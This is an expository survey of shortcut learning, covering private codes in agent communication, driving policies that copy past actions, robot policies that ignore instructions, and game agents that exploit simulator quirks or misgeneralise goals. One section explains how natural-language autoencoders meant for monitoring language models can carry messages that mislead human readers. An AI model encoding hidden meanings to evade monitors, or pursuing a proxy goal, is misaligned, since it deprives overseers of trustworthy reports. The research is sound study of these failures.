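In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained seven models for each setting and altered the two agents' pictures independently with random crops and colour distortion. SimCLR's designers had used the same changes to stop networks from matching pictures by colour. The average rank of same-class pictures improved from 57 to 42, but success fell from 94% to 72%. Altering both pictures may matter because a sender can learn to undo a change that affects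 only its own picture.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, applied the noise test to this remedy, which machine-learning researchers call data augmentation. The sender saw only the target picture and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver then tried to pick the target from 128 pictures. They trained the agents with and without random cropping, colour distortion and blur, and with either separate vision networks or a shared one. The table shows results on unaltered test pictures, for which random guessing would be correct 0.8% of the time.

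| Training | Familiar categories | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, separate networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| No augmentation, shared network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Augmentation, separate networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Augmentation, shared network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

With augmentation, the agents' success at communicating about noise fell to chance. Their success on photographs also fell, so anyone choosing a model by its score would have picked one with a private code. No one could have detected the problem from the first two models' scores, because assigning pictures evenly to 2,048 symbols at random would allow about 97% success, and perfectly naming the 1,000 object categories in the training data would allow about 94%.

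Other evidence also suggests that augmentation changed what the agents learned. A simple object classifier built on the sender's vision network scored below 5% without augmentation and about 60% with it. With augmentation, some symbols corresponded to recognisable themes, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. When Dessì and colleagues also altered the test pictures, the success rate of agents trained without augmentation fell to 2% or less, while agents trained with it succeeded about 65% of the time.

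As they point out, failing to communicate about noise does not prove that symbols have human meanings. A code based on a picture's average colour would probably fail on noise too, because the average of 50,000 random pixels barely changes between images. Agents can also fail on noise without augmentation. When the researchers retrained the sender design from the earlier studies with a newer vision network and 127 distractors, it was at chance on noise without augmentation and slightly above chance with it (3.6%). *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) likewise found every pair of agents at chance on noise.

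### Private codes in English

A related problem now arises with messages in ordinary English. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a short text about a language model's internal activity, and another tries to reconstruct that activity from the text. People want to read these texts to monitor the language model. As in CycleGAN, training rewards accurate reconstruction.

The proof by Ben Zion and colleagues favours reconstruction over picking a target, but it guarantees only that inputs with the same message tend to be alike. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a message means what a human reader would take it to mean. Suppose the first model swaps the words "beaver" and "bayonet" in everything it writes, and the second swaps them back before reconstructing. The score stays the same,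 but the messages mislead a human reader.

Denamganaï tested autoencoders for the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B by checking whether their texts helped a reader choose a true description of a conversation over false ones. A score of 0% means the texts helped no more than texts from the wrong conversations, and 100% means every choice was correct. For Qwen, automated readers scored 58–74% when the false descriptions came from other conversations. When the false descriptions differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model reading the texts scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

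To test whether a private code was responsible, Denamganaï replaced the second model with one that had never trained with the first. For Qwen, the replacement understood the texts as well as the original partner did. For Gemma, the original partner did better than the replacement when the true description kept its original wording, which suggests a private code. But the texts failed to separate close alternatives in both cases, so private codes do not explain the failure. Denamganaï attributes it to the training, which never requires a text to rule out a description that is nearly right.

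## Driving policies that copied their own past actions

In the cases so far, a network's answer to one example did not change the next example. A driving policy's actions do affect what its camera shows a moment later, which allows a kind of shortcut that tests on recorded data cannot reveal.

Many driving policies learn by imitation. An expert, usually a human driver, drives while a recorder stores each observation oₜ and the action aₜ that the expert took. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict the action from the observation by maximising the average of

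log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Designers want the network to predict braking from whatever made the expert brake, such as a pedestrian or a red light. But the formula rewards any accurate prediction, whatever it is based on.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy sees the road and the dashboard, and an otherwise identical policy has the dashboard masked. The first learns to brake only when the light is on, which works well on recordings because braking usually lasts for many frames. When the policy drives the car itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. The second policy has to use the road and drives well. The first policy's mistake,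 treating an effect of the driver's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

The researchers tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games. In one version, the policy also received the expert's previous action, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. In the other, it received random noise in place of the action or, in the games, an unaltered screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the policy that didn't, but played worse.

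De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang and colleagues tested driving policies in a near-photorealistic video game. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its predictions of recorded driving, lowering perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But when the policy drove, the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

Recorded data may not show which inputs are causes. In one of the control tasks, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707. De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions. They first trained a single network to act under every hypothesis about which inputs matter. For n input variables, a hypothesis is a list G of n ones and zeros, and the network computes

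f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X ⊙ G sets every input marked zero to zero. Training with random lists produces 2ⁿ policies in one network. The researchers then ran some of these policies and compared their total rewards, or asked the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagreed most. A linear model estimated how much each variable helped, so they did not have to try every combination.

On both control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to find the true causes. The usual remedy, DAgger, asks an expert to label the states that the learner's own policy reaches. To match the new method's rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on one control task and tens of thousands on the other, far more than the new method used. For the games, the researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 separate variables, which itself lowered performance. Asking the expert did not work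 on the games. The researchers also planted the misleading input in all five tasks, so the experiments do not show that the method works on misleading inputs that occur naturally.

### How copying works

Even with a dashboard light masked, a policy can often infer the last action from two consecutive frames. For example, if the road has not moved between them, the car was standing still. The policy may then learn to copy its past actions, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it observes.

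Suppose a car can only brake or accelerate, and the expert repeats the previous action in 95% of frames. A policy that always copies the previous action is 95% accurate, on new recordings as well as old ones. It is wrong only when the expert changes action, such as when a light turns green. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so if the car starts at a standstill with the brake on, the policy brakes in every frame.

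Copying the previous action is more accurate at higher frame rates. This expert changes action every two seconds on average, so its action repeats in 95% of frames at 10 frames a second and would repeat in 99.5% at 100 frames a second.

A policy can get stuck even if it pays some attention to the road. The previous action gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of continuing to brake. Suppose that the camera image favours accelerating by 10 to 1, and that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the current action. The combined odds are 1.9 to 1 for braking. On recorded data this is the best prediction, because the expert may have been braking for a reason that the image does not show clearly. When the policy drives, its own last action provides no new information about the road, but the policy gives it the same weight. It therefore brakes, and brakes again in the next frame if the image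 stays the same.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They hid velocities, which the policies needed to act well. A policy could estimate velocity from two frames, but it could also recover the last action from them. They then used a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitators were more predictable than the experts they had learned from. For a hopping robot, the imitator's prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn less reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

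### Hiding the past

Giving a policy its history and speed makes its observations more realistic, because a human driver remembers the last few seconds and can read the speedometer. However, this information also makes it easier for the policy to copy its past actions. Removing it is not a general solution, because adding a second frame improved performance in five of the six tasks Wen and colleagues tested.

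They instead used adversarial training, as other researchers did with X-ray models, but here the second network is trained to recover the last action from the policy's representation. The last and current actions are usually similar, so removing everything about the last action would also remove information the policy needs. The second network therefore also receives the current action, so that the policy is trained to remove only the information about the last action that the current action doesn't already provide. The full method also penalises the amount of information in the policy's representation.

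The table shows average rewards in four of the tasks. The dropout column refers to randomly hiding parts of the earlier frame during training.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, dropout | Two frames, full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
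| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |

On Hopper, adversarial training without the information penalty increased the error in predicting the expert's recorded actions about tenfold, but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Anyone choosing by prediction error would have picked the policy with the lower reward. Wen and colleagues report that their method did not yet significantly improve policies that learned from images.

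Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, had dealt with the problem in a policy for Waymo's self-driving cars, trained on about 60 days of driving. Its input was a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and other road users, with a trail showing the car's own positions over the previous eight seconds. They warned that such a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down, and so would never stop when it drove by itself. They therefore removed the trail, except for the current position, from half of the training examples, where the network then had to predict the expert's braking from the rest of the input.

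The final model responded correctly in 20 simulated scenarios with stop signs and 20 without, which is good evidence that it used the signs. But every model that Bansal and colleagues compared had the same dropout, so their results do not show how much dropout helped. Dropout did poorly in Wen and colleagues' tasks, where information about the last action was spread over many inputs.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

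An open-loop test compares a policy's output with what the expert did in a recording. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, in a simulator or on a road, so each action affects what it observes next. A policy that copies past actions can do very well in an open-loop test and fail a closed-loop test completely.

Bansal and colleagues found that the two tests gave conflicting results even with the dropout. A model trained only to imitate had smaller errors on 10,000 recorded examples than their final model, which had also trained on disturbed trajectories and received penalties for collisions and leaving the road. But when both models started away from the centre of the lane on the approach to a curve, the final model recovered in all 20 scenarios and the imitation-only model in none.

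Copying is only one reason for such conflicts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise reasonable alternatives to the recorded action and usually leave out how other road users would react. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator, which can also have faults. Open-loop tests remain popular because they use real recordings and are much cheaper.

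In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the open-loop test on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from real roads. Systems in this test predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Many receive the car's "ego status", meaning its current speed, acceleration and turning angle. The researchers trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on ego status and a navigation command, with no camera images. An earlier camera-free model had used the car's past path, but they left this out because a human driver had produced it.

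The table compares Ego-MLP with two camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, and with a rule that has the car continue straight ahead at its current speed. All figures are averages over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

| System | Distance from recorded path | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead, no cameras | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
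| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

On the two usual measures, distance and collisions, Ego-MLP was about as good as the best camera-based systems. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues introduced a third measure, how often a system leaves the road, which separates the systems better. Ego-MLP left the road more often than UniAD, even when UniAD had no ego status.

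The researchers then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. The model could no longer detect any objects, but its main score, the average distance from the recorded path, rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They describe its planning as largely unaffected, which is too strong, because collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%.

Halving the speed that VAD received, with the images unchanged, increased the distance to 3.19 metres. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since a car really going half as fast would cover less ground. A planner needs to know the car's speed, but the problem is that a system can get a top score using little else.

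More varied recordings make the open-loop test more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) used a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes, and the earlier camera-free model came last in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Better scoring may also help. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same systems on different tests. Among seven systems, distance from the recorded path correlated only weakly with the closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, where −1 would be ideal). UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score.

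A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, checks whether a predicted path collides with anything, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Among eight systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, a very cautious system that ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalised it for going too slowly. With so few systems, neither correlation is precise.

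Newer driving systems built on vision-language models can have the same weakness. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one that receives a camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the previous three seconds. When they removed or scrambled the visual input, the system appeared to depend on it to different degrees in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

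### Robot policies and fragmented data

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, also control robot arms. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and output movements. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups VLAs' failures to follow instructions with copied driving actions. According to the paper, researchers have so far needed either a separate fix for each case or an expert to correct the policy as it runs, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

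*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces one such failure to the structure of the training data. Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets from different laboratories into a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations. Each dataset has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the background. When the researchers asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can, a task found only in a different part of the collection.

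They modelled the problem with two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each dataset, task and viewpoint are independent. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 1 when each fully determines the other and 0 when they are unrelated, is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is ⅓. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a demonstration came from, but this is a smaller part of what the policy needs to know. Only overlap between the datasets can remove the clue itself.

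Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They trained a vision-language-action model called π₀ on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. The policy succeeded 20% of the time and often performed the task it had learned from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task errors. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%.

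More viewpoints did not always help. In a simulated experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because every viewpoint now identified a task.

### Do robot policies follow instructions?

If the scene nearly always reveals the task, ignoring the instruction costs very little in training. *APT* (2026) puts a limit on this cost. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H(a | v) be the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the image. Then

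H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction can improve the best possible prediction of the action. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction. If a scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1%, that uncertainty is only 0.08 bits.

*LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with them. This shows that the test hardly required instructions, but it doesn't show whether the policy trained with instructions used them.

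Changing the task or the scene tests that more directly. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) makes such changes to LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark on which policies often score above 90%, and attributes those scores largely to memorised movements. Rewording an instruction is a weaker test because, as *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) notes, the required movement usually stays the same, so a policy that has memorised it can still pass. Swapping objects or requesting a different task requires a new movement.

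*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs with both of these changes and recorded where the gripper first closed. After a swap, five of the six went almost exclusively to the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. A policy could make this mistake by following either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction, so the paper also tested the policies on unchanged scenes with instructions for a different object. Three policies ignored the new instruction and went to the location for the scene's original task. π₀, π₀-FAST and, in most attempts, π₀.₅ responded to the instruction by going to where the newly requested object had been during training, regardless of where it was now.

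In π₀.₅, the instruction affects the action by two routes. It influences how the model processes the image, which helps it locate the named object, and it feeds directly into the part that generates the action. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately. By a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64. The model could therefore locate the object and sometimes acted on its location, but the direct route often overrode this. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the model reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts, so a test on familiar scenes would not have revealed the conflict.

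The researchers used this result to correct the model without retraining it. π₀.₅ generates an action in small steps, and at each step they replaced the proposed change v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where v_g and v_d are the contributions of the image route and the direct route, and a and b set the strength of the correction. On a larger set of tests with moved objects, the share of attempts that reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share that completed the task rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The method depends on the model being able to locate the object. In π₀, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object at all.

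The training data do not fully determine which shortcut a policy learns. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that policies built on different vision-language models differed substantially in how much they relied on visual shortcuts after training on the same dataset. Faults in the tests can also make results harder to interpret. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that 8,493 of the 10,030 test variants in LIBERO-Plus, another extension of LIBERO, have technical settings such as camera and lighting parameters appended to the instruction. When a policy fails on one of these variants, the cause could be the new camera angle or the stray text.

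## Game and navigation agents that relied on quirks of the simulator

Unlike driving policies that learn to imitate an expert from a fixed set of recordings, an agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting in a simulator such as a video game, often for millions of steps. Simulators run on simple programmed rules, so things coincide in them more regularly than in the real world. When one of these coincidences predicts which action will earn reward, the agent can learn it as a shortcut.

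### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Pong is a video version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the ball gets past their opponent. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. Trained agents easily beat the game's built-in opponent, and a viewer would assume they follow the ball.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports tests of SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen and their positions, then computes relations between them, such as vertical distance. It chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

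An agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle because the game moves the paddle towards that height, with a small delay. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the paddle and the ball. They add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

Agents with ordinary image networks relied on the same cue. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Attribution maps had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played as intended.

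An agent might also fail this test simply because it has never seen a screen with one paddle. A better test keeps the opponent's paddle visible and intervenes on how it moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) does this by editing the game's memory as it runs. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the edit overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the paddle stands still until the agent has hit the ball back.

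The table shows typical scores. The first six agents learned from images and differ mainly in their training algorithms. The next two also learned from the game's objects, which one received as separate image layers and the other as a list of coordinates.

| Player | Ordinary game | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
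| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Object layers | 19 | 17 |
| Object coordinates | 19 | −20 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Five of the six image-based agents went from winning to losing heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, lost little, but it was one of the two weakest in the ordinary game. The human players, non-experts with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, did slightly better against the freezing opponent. This suggests that the change did not make the game harder, but the comparison is weak because they lost badly in both versions.

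The agent that received coordinates did worst against the freezing opponent. It had the exact positions of both the ball and the paddle, so the cleaner input gave the intended cue no advantage. The agent with object layers kept nearly all of its score. But it had trained on 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the input format may not be the reason.

In the 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues also tried to prevent the SCoBots from relying on the opponent by deleting it from their list of objects and retraining them. The new agents scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not depend on the opponent.

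The 2025 study also tested agents on simplified versions of 15 Atari games, and concluded that they consistently learn shortcuts. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, stopping all the cars lowered i-DQN's score from 33 to 0 but raised people's from 18 to 36. A drop in score isn't enough to identify a shortcut, however. In Breakout, colouring the paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4, perhaps only because the agent had never seen them in that colour. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong, where the decision tree had already pointed to a particular cue.

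### Timers, clouds and memorised moves

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character runs from left to right, and rewarded them for moving right. Attribution maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen as a cue for the agents, as well as clouds and background textures.

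The game is deterministic, so an agent that plays a level the same way every time reaches each obstacle at the same timer reading. It can therefore learn when to jump from the timer, without looking at the obstacles. The clouds also show how far the character has come, because they drift backwards as it moves forwards.

To check that the timer was sufficient, the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached their training target of 5,000 points. That doesn't prove that agents with a full view use the timer, so the researchers also trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out. Average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The improvement may have been modest partly because the clouds and textures were still there.

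Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, because the agent fits details of what it sees that have no bearing on how the game works. They studied it in a simple control problem where the observation contains the true state s twice:

o = (W_c·s, W_θ·s).

The matrix W_c is the same in every level and stands for meaningful features, such as the character and its enemies. W_θ changes from level to level and stands for features such as the background. Each matrix preserves the whole state, so an agent can recover s from either part. If the best action is P·s, then in a single training level the policy

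a = α·P·W_cᵀ·(W_c·s) + (1 − α)·P·W_θᵀ·(W_θ·s)

gives exactly the best action for every value of α, because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ are both the identity matrix. Training reward therefore cannot distinguish a policy that uses only meaningful features (α = 1) from one that uses only the background (α = 0). In a new level W_θ is different, and the second term produces errors. The researchers proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent does not remove this term. In experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the size of the background part. Adding extra linear layers reduced the gap, even though such layers do not let the policy represent anything new.

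An even cruder strategy in a deterministic game is to memorise a good sequence of moves and ignore the screen. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) recounts that Machado and colleagues pointed this out in a 2018 review of the Atari games. Under the standard protocol, the game now repeats the previous action with a probability of 25%, whatever the agent chooses. A memorised sequence of 20 moves, each different from the one before, would then play out as planned only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰).

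This randomness makes memorised moves and timers less useful, because the agent no longer reaches the same place at the same moment. It doesn't affect a cue that remains accurate however the game unfolds. All the agents in the 2025 Pong tests had trained with 25% repeated actions.

### Habits that make a cue reliable

The cue in Pong was reliable even during random play, but the Sonic timer was reliable only because the agent had settled into a routine. Suau and colleagues call the second case policy confounding, in which the agent's own policy creates a correlation between an observation and the right action, and the agent then learns to rely on that correlation.

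One demonstration uses a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end gives a reward of 1. The other goal gives a reward of -1, and every step gives -0.1. The agent sees the signal only once, but it can remember past observations. It soon learns to take the upper row after a green signal and the lower row after a purple one.

From then on, it no longer needs to remember the signal. While the agent is still moving at random, being in the upper row says nothing about the signal:

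P(green | upper row) = ½.

Once it always takes the upper row after green, and only then, this probability becomes 1, and the agent can choose its goal by location. But location has no effect on which goal is correct. If an experimenter placed the agent in the upper row, the signal would still be green only half the time, which statisticians write as

P(green | do(upper row)) = ½.

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding as a difference between what an agent's internal summary of its situation predicts while the agent follows its policy and what it would predict if someone set the variables in that summary from outside.

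To expose the habit, researchers put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one row to the other. The agent could have taken the resulting routes in the original maze, so the ice adds no new places or rewards. An agent that remembered the signal could still reach the correct goal, but agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's behaviour, could no longer do so.

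This is the reverse of the two-cue example, in which training favours the shortcut first and gradually corrects it. Here, performance on the icy maze rose early in training and fell once the agents had settled on their two routes. The researchers also altered the remembered signal and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 steps, altering the signal had a large effect in the upper right of the maze, but later in training it had none there. The agent had learned to use the signal there and then stopped, because nothing in its routine penalised it for ignoring the signal.

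Agents are less likely to form such habits if they train on more varied behaviour. DQN, an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience, kept performing well on the ice when it stored 100,000 steps, including many from its early, exploratory phase. When it stored only 10,000 steps, its performance declined, but it generalised well again when the researchers made it keep taking 10% of its actions at random. PPO stopped deteriorating when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones.

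Random actions did not solve the problem in another maze, where the agent had to collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. During training it always began at the same end, so it already had the key by the time it neared the door. When the researchers started it near the door, it behaved as though it had the key. Random actions probably helped less here because an agent that usually moves towards the door will seldom arrive there without the key.

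These environments are very small, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. Their remedies also work only on correlations that the agent's behaviour creates. DQN failed in Pong despite its stored experience because the opponent follows the ball however the agent plays.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

Designers can vary the environment instead of the agent's behaviour. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

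The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward in training.

Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a simple program that randomly alternated between three ways of moving right did only 3.63 percentage points worse. The trained agent may have done better only because it could avoid monsters and lava.

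Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels, to measure how much variety would correct the behaviour. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares reduced them further. One reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, estimated from its graph that 2% cut the failure rate to a third. The same reader noticed a possible drawback, that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often.

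Altering 2% of the levels has a surprisingly large effect, since those levels provide so little of the reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the altered levels, as the simple program did, it misses the coin in the other 45% and loses less than 1% of its total training reward. Evidently, a few exceptions can be enough to teach an agent the intended rule when that rule is easy to learn.

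Agents can also learn to find the coin without seeing it in every position during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. A maze task required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and they went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner helped, but agents continued to use location until that region was quite large. They lost little by doing so, because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

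"Running to the end" could describe at least two rules, moving right or going to the wall where the coin had been. To tell which rule the agents followed, the researchers used a wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right.

The agent also had a second network output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, whether or not a coin was there, and fell as the agent walked through the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so inspecting the critic would have given a wrong idea of what the policy would do.

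Attribution maps from an earlier study seemed to show that a CoinRun agent valued the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the maps generally no longer showed positive value for the coin. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so unfamiliar graphics could explain some of the change.

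### Colour, shape and the random seed

When several rules fit the training data equally well, small accidents of training can decide which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Nearly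 all of them could navigate equally well.

Much of the agents' apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice between the image's colour channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. An agent that uses the green channel can see a green line or a yellow gem but not a red line, at least on a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by giving agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so something else was also involved.

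Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Test results from one agent may therefore not apply to another, even if both were trained with the same code and on the same kinds of levels.

### Truer physics and random simulators

A simulator can let an agent do things that are impossible in reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy of it, then tested nine navigation models both in the copy and on a real robot. In the simulator, an agent that ran into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, instead of stopping. The agents had learned to use this sliding to get through spaces that a real robot could not pass.

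The researchers calculated the correlation between the nine models' success rates in simulation and their success rates on the robot. With the simulator's usual settings it was 0.18, so the simulated scores were poor predictors of performance in the real laboratory. After the researchers tuned the settings, which included switching off sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the tuned settings may fit this laboratory and robot better than others. But the size of the change suggests that the original simulated scores had largely measured how well each model exploited the simulator.

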